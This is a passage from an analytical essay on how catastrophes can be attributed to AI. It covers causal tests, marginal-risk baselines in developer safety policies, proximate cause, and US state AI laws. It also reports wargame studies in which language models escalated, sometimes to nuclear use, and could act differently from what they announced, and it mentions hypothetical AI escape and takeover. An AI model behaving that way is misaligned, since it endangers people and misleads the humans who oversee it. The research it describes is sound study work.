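It is also the hardest to estimate. If we remove one warning from one afternoon, it is fairly clear what stays the same. It is much less clear if we remove AI from twenty years of history. In the institutions case, courts and newsrooms that were short of money might have cut experienced staff anyway, or handed their work to simpler software. The risk without AI could then be close to the actual risk or far below it, depending on what we assume would have happened instead.

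Even the date that counts as "before AI" is unclear. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023-level technology as an example of a "pre-AI" baseline, although millions of people were already using chatbots that year.

### When something else would have done it

Suppose the leaders in the war case launch at noon because of the tool's false warning. At one o'clock a faulty radar gives a false alarm, which they would also have believed. Without the tool, a war would still have started an hour later, so the tool fails the but-for test. The radar fails it too, because the leaders have already launched. The test then implies that neither alarm caused the war, which is hard to accept.

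Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the event before a waiting backup can. Lewis's first solution was to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. This works when the first cause also stops the backup. In his example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second doesn't fire because she sees the first pull her trigger. Once the bullet is in the air, the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. But the noon launch doesn't stop the radar. If the noon missiles had all failed in flight, the leaders would have fired again at one, so the war doesn't depend on any link in the chain.

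A war starting at one o'clock would have been a different war only if events are defined very narrowly. Lewis resisted such definitions, because almost anything that affected an event's timing would then be one of its causes. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives the example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. Few people would say the rain caused the fire. Under the narrow definition, though, it did, and a diplomat who postponed a war for a month would be one of the war's causes.

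Another solution is the NESS test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the outcome. Here one such set was the tool's warning, leaders who trusted it, missiles that were ready, and the fact that nobody had launched yet. These conditions were enough for a war, but would not have been without the warning, so the warning was a cause. A similar set for the radar would also have to include the fact that nobody had launched yet, which was no longer true by one o'clock, so the radar was not a cause.

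Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same answer with equations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simplified version of their definition. Let each variable be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- *T* = 1 (the tool gives a false warning)
- *R* = 1 (the radar gives a false alarm)
- *N* = *T* (the leaders launch at noon if the tool warns them)
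- *O* = *R* and not *N* (they launch at one if the radar alarm sounds and they haven't already launched)
- *W* = *N* or *O* (there is a war if they launch at either time)

In fact they launch at noon, not at one, so *N* = 1, *O* = 0 and *W* = 1. If we change *T* to 0, as the but-for test does, *N* becomes 0, *O* becomes 1, and there is still a war. Halpern and Pearl also let us hold other variables at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. There was no launch at one, so we can hold *O* at 0. Changing *T* to 0 then makes both *N* and *W* 0, so the tool's warning was a cause. The radar was not a cause, because changing *R* to 0 leaves *N* at 1 and so never prevents the war, whichever other variables we hold fixed.

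Holding *O* fixed isolates how the war actually started. But it describes a situation no policy would have produced, in which the radar alarm sounds and leaders who would believe it still don't launch. An investigator who wants to know what started the war can use the Halpern–Pearl definition, but a defence ministry deciding whether to buy the tool needs the ordinary but-for test. If a war is coming within the hour anyway, refusing the tool achieves almost nothing, so the ministry should also fix the radar.

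Overdetermination is a different problem, because neither cause preempts the other. Suppose the group in the pandemic case asks two chatbots for the same missing step, and both give a correct answer. Either answer would have been enough, so neither passes the but-for test. Under the NESS test both are causes, since each belongs to a sufficient set that doesn't need the other. Earlier versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition also count each answer as a cause, because they allow the investigator to assume that the other chatbot refused. Halpern's 2015 version allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values, and with the second answer in place, removing the first changes nothing. Under that version the two answers together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

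The definitions are still changing. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that both main theories of this type violate a plausible principle about such cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later revisions, including one that builds NESS-style sets into the equations.

AI as a whole can still pass the but-for test even though neither chatbot does. If the group had no other way to get the step, there would have been no pandemic without a chatbot that could supply it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares this situation with a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each company can truthfully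 say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

### Catastrophes that AI prevents

AI might also prevent wars and pandemics, for example if a warning tool correctly identifies an exercise that human analysts had mistaken for an attack. AI's gross effect is the number of catastrophes it causes, and its net effect is that number minus the number it prevents. In the table of 1,000 decades, the net effect is always 10 extra pandemics, but the gross effect ranges from 10 to 30.

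The difference is greatest when AI reduces the total risk. In the earlier example, AI lowered the chance of existential catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but 3 of those 8 percentage points came from catastrophes that AI caused. The formula gives a lower bound of (8 − 10)/8, or −25%, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. If none of the AI-caused catastrophes would have happened anyway, the true probability of causation is 3/8, or 37.5%. Evidence that AI makes the world safer overall is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't cause a particular disaster.

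A government that must either keep a warning tool or scrap it needs to know only the tool's net effect. If the tool prevents five wars for every three it causes, keeping it is better than having no tool. But the government may have a better option, such as requiring a second source to confirm every warning, which might avoid most of the three wars and still prevent most of the five. To see this possibility, it needs the gross figures for wars caused and wars prevented.

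Those figures are hard to get because prevented wars leave so little evidence. Investigators can search the records of a war that happened, but they may not be able to tell when a tool has averted one. Counting known incidents will therefore tend to make the tools' overall effect look worse than it is. Companies that sell the tools have the opposite incentive, to count every period of calm as a success.

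A single event can also be both a threat and a protection. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. By Lewis's chain of causes, the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking, which strikes many people as wrong. A false alarm from an AI tool might frighten two governments into setting up a hotline that prevents a later war. By Lewis's definition the tool kept the peace, though it would be odd to give it credit for that.

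### Marginal risk

AI developers estimate marginal risk more often than the total risk from AI, which they rarely try to estimate. Marginal risk is the risk that one system adds to what already exists, including other AI systems. The idea became prominent in a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that these models should be judged by how much they add to the risk from existing technology. A model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

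Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes. The assessor specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk and examines the existing defences. The assessor also gives evidence of the risk that releasing the model would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

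Developers have since written similar comparisons into their safety policies, but with different baselines. In mid-2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* found that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before adding safeguards, while Microsoft compared a model with the tools available at the time, including open models. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published policies by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could do so only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

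Meta's first policy, from 2025, came close to a but-for test for a single model. A model reached the highest risk level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so two equally dangerous rival models would both fall below that level. In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* changed the main standard to whether a model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, and kept the stricter wording for only part of the highest level. The new standard can cover both rivals, but Meta defines a substantial contribution only as "a material factor", which leaves a lot to judgment.

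The same document uses two baselines. Meta decides which outcomes to cover by asking whether people could already achieve them without general-purpose AI. But it defines uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, as comparisons with a group that may use existing AI models. As those models improve, a new model will seem to add less, even if it is just as dangerous as one tested earlier.

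Every developer can therefore report truthfully that it adds very little risk while AI as a whole adds a lot. This can happen when several models offer the same help. Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help the group in the pandemic case. The risk is 2% if none of the models is available and 3% if at least one is. Withholding any one model would leave the risk at 3%, so the marginal risk of each is zero, even though withholding all five would reduce the risk to 2%.

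Risk can also grow through small steps. Suppose the risk starts at 2% and each of ten new models raises it by 0.1 percentage points. Each developer compares its model with those already available and finds an increase too small to require action. After the tenth release, the risk is 3%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that when baselines keep moving, the total risk may grow without anyone noticing.

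The two cases need different remedies. Someone who collected all ten reports could add the small steps and get the right total of one percentage point, but adding the five reports from the duplicated models gives zero. Measuring each model at the time of its release doesn't help, because the first company then gets the whole percentage point and the other four get nothing, although the models are identical. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each model's contribution over every order in which the models could have appeared.

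One argument in the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post that attacks the concept of marginal risk, is that with only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from any one of them should be at least about a tenth of the total. A reply gives a counterexample with three developers who are each very likely to cause a catastrophe independently. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a total risk of 89.28%, because the other two would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway.

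There is still a good argument for using marginal risk. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, an expensive safeguard on one more model may protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage when others are less careful, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. European transport regulators use a related principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. That works well for railways, which are already very safe, but it would offer much less protection where existing systems were dangerous.

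The argument also depends on the models being substitutes. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker may not know that the rival's model is more dangerous, may find it hard to switch, or may get further by using both. Accident risks add up across models. Harmful medical advice reaches more people if two popular chatbots give it. If each of two systems independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so a company that treats a rival's system as a reason to relax its own safeguards would nearly double the risk.

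Measuring every model against a world without AI would prevent risk creep, but it can lead to double counting. All five companies in the duplication example would report the same percentage point of risk, and anyone who added the reports would get five. Marginal risk remains a reasonable guide for a company that controls only its own model and can't influence the others. But a government that can set rules for all five companies is choosing between a 3% risk and a 2% risk, and five accurate reports of zero marginal risk don't help it choose.

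## Proximate cause and the human decisions in between

In the pandemic case, the chatbot passes the but-for test because the pandemic would not have happened without it. The attackers' parents pass it just as clearly, and so do John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley, who developed the transistor that modern computers depend on at Bell Labs in the late 1940s. Yet nobody thinks any of these people caused the pandemic.

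Lawyers shorten the list of causes by looking for a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible for it. This closeness has little to do with time or distance, so someone who plants a bomb with a one-year timer is still a proximate cause of the explosion. Forecasters have borrowed the term, as McCaslin and colleagues did in defining extinction due to AI, so their forecasts depend partly on what "proximate" means.

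### How the law shortens the list

Courts often ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. In *The Wagon Mound*, a case decided in 1961, a ship's crew had carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged a wharf. The judges accepted that the crew could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, so the ship's operators were not liable for the fire. The inventors of the transistor would have a stronger defence against liability for an AI catastrophe, because they had even less reason to foresee one.

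AI developers would find it harder to argue that the pandemic case was unforeseeable, because they test their models for this danger. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Courts rarely require a defendant to have foreseen details such as the exact pathogen or the attackers' names.

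A related rule limits liability to the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a friend's toe. Giving the child the gun was careless because it might go off. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the man is not liable for it, although he would be liable for a shooting. Releasing a chatbot without checking whether it helps people make pathogens is careless because someone might make one, so the pandemic falls within the risk. The institutions case is harder. A court that buys unreliable software may be careless towards the people whose cases it decides, but a breakdown in food distribution twenty years later is a very different kind of harm.

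The third limit concerns what other people do after the careless act. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives the classic account. In one of its examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, the smoker has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it. A free, deliberate and informed human act meant to produce the harm usually breaks the causal link between the harm and earlier events. An extraordinary coincidence can also break it, as when a tree happens to fall on a man someone has just knocked down.

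Hart and Honoré thought that judges were applying principles people already use in everyday life. Others think that judges decide who ought to pay and then call that person's act the proximate cause. In the 1928 New York case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, Judge William Andrews called the law's decision to stop tracing consequences at some point "practical politics". Proximate cause can help determine whether AI caused a catastrophe if Hart and Honoré are right, but on Andrews's view a forecaster who uses the term is partly predicting whom people will want to hold liable.

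### Do people cause the catastrophe instead?

Someone could use Hart and Honoré's principle to argue that AI never causes the catastrophes it helps with:

1. In these catastrophes, a human decision comes between what the AI system does and the harm.
2. That decision is free, deliberate and informed.
3. When such a decision comes between an earlier event and a harm, the person who made it caused the harm, and the earlier event did not.
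4. Therefore people cause these catastrophes, and AI does not.

The argument doesn't apply to the takeover case, where no human decides to help the AI system. In other cases, its strength depends on what the people in between know and are free to do.

The argument applies best to the group in the pandemic case, whose members knew what the pathogen would do and released it to kill people. By Hart and Honoré's principle, they caused the pandemic, and the chatbot only gave them the means.

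Some older court decisions drew the line this way. In a Kentucky case of 1910, a railway company had carelessly spilled petrol in a street, and a man struck a match that set it off. The court held that the company could be liable if he had only been careless, perhaps while lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire, even though the spill and the explosion were the same in both cases.

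Later courts have been less willing to excuse carelessness because someone else then committed a crime. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped at night while the officers in charge were asleep, and damaged a yacht. Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable, because this was the kind of harm that careful supervision would have prevented. Under a similar rule in American law, a crime doesn't excuse conduct that was careless because it made that crime likely.

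Developers put safeguards on questions about pathogens because a few users may be murderers. A developer that left those safeguards out could hardly argue that a murderer's intervention was unexpected. Hart and Honoré might reply that the developer had provided an opportunity for harm without causing it, and that the law can hold people liable for either. This reply preserves their principle, but it also means that the developer could still be liable even if the attackers caused the pandemic.

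The argument's conclusion that AI was not a cause at all is also too strong. Even if the attackers deserve to be called *the* cause, the chatbot can still be *a* cause. If the attackers had no other source of help, a refusal would have prevented the pandemic, however guilty they were.

In the war case, the leaders give the order deliberately, but they falsely believe that an attack has begun, so the second premise is false. The law has long treated people who act on false information differently from those who know what they are doing. In an English case of 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and her five-year-old son later gave some to the baby, who died. The court held the mother guilty of murder. Neither the nurse nor the boy had broken the chain of causation, because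 neither knew what was in the bottle.

Unlike the mother, the warning tool has no intentions, and a head of government has more responsibility for checking the facts than a five-year-old does. If the leaders ignored a warning from the manufacturer that the tool often mistook exercises for attacks, their decision would be better informed and they would bear more of the blame. But with only minutes to decide, they might have no way to check the facts. A decision can therefore be partly informed, while the argument depends on classifying it as either informed or not.

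Suppose a person must approve each action an AI system proposes, and approves whatever appears on the screen. The first premise looks true, since nothing happens without a human decision, but a timer that approved each action automatically would lead to almost the same outcomes.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that an operator has stopped making real decisions, because a good system should get most of its proposals approved. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who rejects 45 of the wrong ones and approves everything else has an approval rate of 95.5%. An operator who rejects only one of the wrong ones has a rate of 99.9%. These rates are close, but the first operator stops 90% of the errors and the second stops 2%. To find out whether a human decision really comes between the system and the harm, investigators need to know what the operator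 did when the system was wrong, and whether the operator had the time and information to notice the error.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An organization could put a person in that position on purpose to avoid blame. If any human approval broke the chain of causation, the weakest supervision would protect the organization as well as the best.

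### Choosing "the" cause

All three cases have several causes, yet people usually want to name one. John Stuart Mill doubted there was a scientific basis for doing so. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he considered a man who eats a particular dish and dies. People say the dish killed him, although he might have survived it with a stronger constitution or in better health. For Mill, the real cause was the whole set of conditions that together produced his death. In the war case, that set includes the tool, the leaders and the missiles, so neither AI nor people alone would be the cause.

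The philosopher Germund Hesslow thought the choice was less arbitrary than that. In *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), he argued that people explain an event by comparing it with cases where it didn't happen and picking out what was different. Oxygen rarely explains a house fire because the houses that didn't burn had oxygen too. If an inquiry compares the state that went to war with one that faced the same exercise without an AI tool and stayed at peace, the difference is the tool. If it compares that state with one whose tool gave the same false warning but whose leaders waited, the difference is the order to launch. Each answer is correct for its comparison, and an inquiry could reach either one by choosing which state to study.

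Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe gave a more general account in *Cause and Norm* (2009). They argued that people tend to pick out as the cause whatever was abnormal, meaning unusual or against a rule, because people more readily imagine that part having gone normally.

One of their experiments described a hospital intern who needed two signatures to give a patient a drug for kidney problems. The pharmacist checked that the drug was in stock and signed. The doctor also signed, although hospital policy forbade using the drug for this purpose because of its dangerous side effects. The patient recovered. Both signatures were necessary, but participants agreed more strongly that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than that the pharmacist's did. Since the outcome was good, participants were not simply looking for someone to blame.

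Other psychologists, including Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann, think participants in such experiments may take "caused" to mean something like "was accountable for". If so, the results are weaker evidence of how people understand causation. They would still help predict what people will call "caused by AI", because forecasters and journalists use the same ambiguous word.

If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, what people name as the cause of a catastrophe could change even when the risk doesn't. Because an AI tool that warns of nuclear attack would be unusual today, many people would name it as the cause of a war it helped start. If every nuclear power used one, the tool would seem normal, and people would be more likely to name the leaders who failed to check its warning. The share of disasters attributed to AI might therefore fall as AI became more common. A developer that broke its own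 published safety policy would also look more like the cause than one that followed a weak policy, even if their chatbots had given the attackers identical help.

### Where medicine stops

Doctors and statisticians also have to choose one cause, but they use a different rule. The World Health Organization defines the underlying cause of death as the disease or injury that started the sequence of events leading directly to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced a fatal injury. Suppose an old man falls, breaks his hip, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies. The doctor writes pneumonia on the first line of the death certificate, then the broken hip, then the fall. Pneumonia is the immediate cause, but statisticians record the fall as the underlying cause, mainly because preventing the fall would also prevent everything that follows.

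A lawyer looking for an intervening act works back from the harm and tends to stop at the last free and informed decision. Under the medical rule, the cause is whatever started the sequence. In the war case, the tool's false warning leads to the order to launch, the nuclear strikes, smoke, failed harvests and finally hunger, which causes most of the deaths. The medical rule would attribute those deaths to something earlier than the hunger, possibly the warning.

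It could also go further back, to the exercise that the tool misread or the quarrel that led to the standoff. Death certificates avoid this problem because doctors can enter only diseases, injuries and the circumstances of accidents and violence, not the policies that made an accident likely. So when a smoker dies of lung cancer, the underlying cause is usually the cancer, and doctors can list smoking in a separate part of the form, for conditions that contributed to the death but weren't part of the main sequence.

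Anyone keeping similar statistics on catastrophes would have to decide which kinds of cause could go on the form. An office that allowed "error by an AI system" might record the war case as an AI catastrophe, while an office that allowed only weapons, diseases and natural events would record it as a nuclear war, even if both followed the rule about finding the start of the sequence perfectly. A separate space for contributing conditions would at least keep AI in the second office's records. It would also suit the institutions case, where AI worked slowly and had no obvious place in the final sequence.

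### The case against looking for the last cause

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019) that people concerned with AI risk focused too much on the last step before the harm. They saw most discussions as being about either misuse, where a person uses AI to do something harmful, or accidents, where an AI system does something its makers didn't intend. Both kinds of discussion focus on the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The remedies then tend to address the same step, for example by punishing the user or making the system more reliable.

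Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding structural risk, which arises from how technology and the environment in which people make decisions shape each other. They gave the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake. They feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident, but that description leaves out the competition that led people to accept the danger.

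Many historians have argued that Europe's railway timetables helped bring about the First World War, because governments had to mobilize quickly or risk being too late. The railways worked as intended and nobody had misused them. AI could likewise make leaders fear that waiting would be fatal, even if each system worked properly and each decision was reasonable for the person making it.

This is a strong objection to using proximate cause to decide what to prevent. In the institutions case, someone looking for the last free decision would find a minister who mishandled the food shortage, or perhaps nobody in particular. A better minister might only have delayed the collapse. Anyone trying to prevent another collapse would learn more from the twenty years in which staff left and nobody replaced them.

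But structural causes are easy to find and hard to rule out, because competition, pressure and new technology are part of the background to nearly everything. Proximate cause was designed to avoid this problem. Structural explanations can also make real choices look inevitable. If one company keeps the emergency brake on under the same pressure, the other company's engineers had an alternative. A structural claim needs evidence that different people in the same position would probably have done much the same thing.

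The categories also cover different parts of a single event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies the use of AI to make biological and similar weapons as intentional human action. It lists the model's dangerous capability as the hazard and the weapon's release as the event that follows, so under this scheme the pandemic case is human misuse of an AI hazard. Chin admits that separating hazards from other sources of risk is partly subjective, and chose capabilities because they are dual-use, meaning that the same biological knowledge can help with medical research or with a weapon.

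### Causal wording in laws and company policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and then rewrote it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

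The wording of the California law below comes from AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains New York's first version, and the Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) contains the amended definition.

| Rule | Status | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | "materially contribute" |
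| New York RAISE Act, first version | Replaced | "caused or materially enabled", with extra conditions if a human inflicts the harm |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | "materially contribute" |
| Anthropic's policy, first version | Replaced | An AI model directly causes the devastation, which would not have occurred without it |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Effective July 2026 | None in the definition of catastrophic risk |

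The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model also gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

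The pandemic case would probably count. The attackers' decision to release the pathogen makes no difference, because the law covers cases where someone uses the weapon. No one has to prove that the pandemic would not have happened without the chatbot. The main doubt is whether the help was "expert-level". Solving problems the group could not solve alone seems to qualify, but only explaining terms from a school textbook might not. The law doesn't define "materially", so a court would have to decide how much help is enough.

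The law also makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that underlies modern chatbots. If the group could have found the same instructions in a library, the chatbot's answer doesn't count. It still counts if the only other source was a rival's chatbot, because the law compares the answer with what was available without foundation models. The exception covers information, though, and much of what a chatbot offers is help with applying it, such as explaining why the group's last attempt failed, which a library can't do.

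New York's amended definition has the same causal wording and exceptions, so it would give the same result. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that is not yet law, has the same exceptions.

New York's first version was closer to Hart and Honoré. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

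In the pandemic case, the chatbot's help could well be a substantial factor, and a refusal might have prevented the harm. It is harder to say whether the attack was a "probable consequence" of that help. If one user in a hundred million tries to start a pandemic, any particular user is extremely unlikely to try, but about ten out of a billion users will. Using the same figures, a developer could call the attack a freak event and a prosecutor could call it almost certain. The answer depends on whether the court looks at one user or at everyone the developer served.

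The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York dropped both the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" requirements, and calls the new standard broad. But New York also changed how the definition is used. The first version banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces that ban with duties to publish and report, and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million. A broad causal test is easier to defend when meeting it requires a company to assess a danger or file a report.

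Neither version lets victims sue under the act, and both let a developer argue that some other person or factor was responsible. Victims who wanted compensation would have to rely on other law, where proximate cause and intervening acts would matter again. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from AI, has written a model bill that would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for harm "caused by an AI model". Developers could still dispute causation under strict liability, so the attackers' decision could still be their best defence.

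Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a much stricter test. It covered devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. Anthropic evidently meant to include harm carried out by human attackers, since it gave terrorists' use of a model to create bioweapons as an example. Read literally, though, "directly" might exclude the pandemic case, because people made and released the pathogen. The but-for condition is a bigger problem. As with Meta's first policy, if two companies' chatbots could each have given the missing help, neither would meet the definition.

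The current definition avoids this by having no causal test. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, and explicitly declines to adopt a legal definition such as California's. The pandemic case clearly fits, since existential threats are one of the definition's examples. The war and institutions cases might also fit, because another example is the destabilization of global systems. This makes the definition useful for deciding what to worry about, but two people could apply it to the same event and disagree without either making a mistake.

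The thresholds that call for safeguards are worded more precisely, and they concern what a model could do rather than what it has caused. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at a model that could "significantly help threat actors" cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to match the threat more closely. In version 3.4, a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would "otherwise require" one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, but the test of the model's contribution is stricter. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a developer can't use a rival's newer model as an excuse here either.

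The separate threshold for known types of weapon fits the group in the pandemic case better, because it concerns help for people with basic training and the group is not a well-resourced team of scientists. A model that could guide such a group through making a new and deadlier pathogen would very likely cross both thresholds. Anthropic can apply either threshold before anyone releases a pathogen, and without deciding whether the attackers or the chatbot would be to blame.

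The two state laws fit the other cases less well. The warning tool doesn't escape anyone's control, and the leaders who order the strike are at least nominally supervising the tool. It might count as expert-level assistance with releasing a nuclear weapon, but only if it were built on a powerful enough model, and both laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government. The institutions case falls outside both laws because they require a single incident and its harm builds up over twenty years. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also count deaths that accumulate from one developer's models over twelve months, so it might cover part of such a decline if anyone could show which deaths the models had caused.

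## A war that AI escalated

Great-power war is Ord's example of an existential risk factor, and AI could make such a war more likely in at least four ways. One is a false warning, as in the war case. AI could also leave leaders less time to decide, or help one state find and destroy the weapons that another relies on to deter an attack. Or it could become so valuable that a state goes to war to stop a rival from getting ahead.

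| Route | Example | AI's part in the war |
|---|---|---|
| False warning or bad advice | A tool mistakes an exercise for an attack | Trigger |
| Less time to decide | Both armies act faster than their leaders can follow | Background condition |
| Threat to a rival's deterrent | New sensors find missile launchers that used to be safe | Background condition, or a trigger if a new system sets off the crisis |
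| Race for AI dominance | A state bombs its rival's data centres | The thing fought over |

### False warnings and bad advice

American early-warning systems already use partly automatic technology to detect and track missile launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could change how these systems process, check and present that information. Progress so far seems slow. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The war described here would not break that promise, because people give the order.

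On this route AI is the trigger. As the war case showed, a false warning can pass the but-for test, and leaders who believe it don't clearly break the chain of causation. But if a tool describes the crisis correctly and gives bad advice, such as recommending a nuclear threat, leaders who follow it know what they are doing. By Hart and Honoré's principle, they caused what followed, even if they would never have thought of the threat themselves.

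Either way, the tool makes a difference only if people trust it. Writers on military AI often worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross looked for it in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), using a close replica of an AI system that helps soldiers choose targets, and found none. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

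Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, and then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the others. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may help people judge when to trust AI. But the cadets also got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the others, so they had less reason to change their minds.

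Distrust of machines can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A head of government might likewise go to war after ignoring an AI tool that correctly reported a military exercise. The tool would have failed to prevent the war, but the war would also have happened without it.

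### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have put language models in the leaders' place. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they behaved differently when the scenario changed.

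Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher on this scale. The other side saw the result but could not tell that it was an accident.

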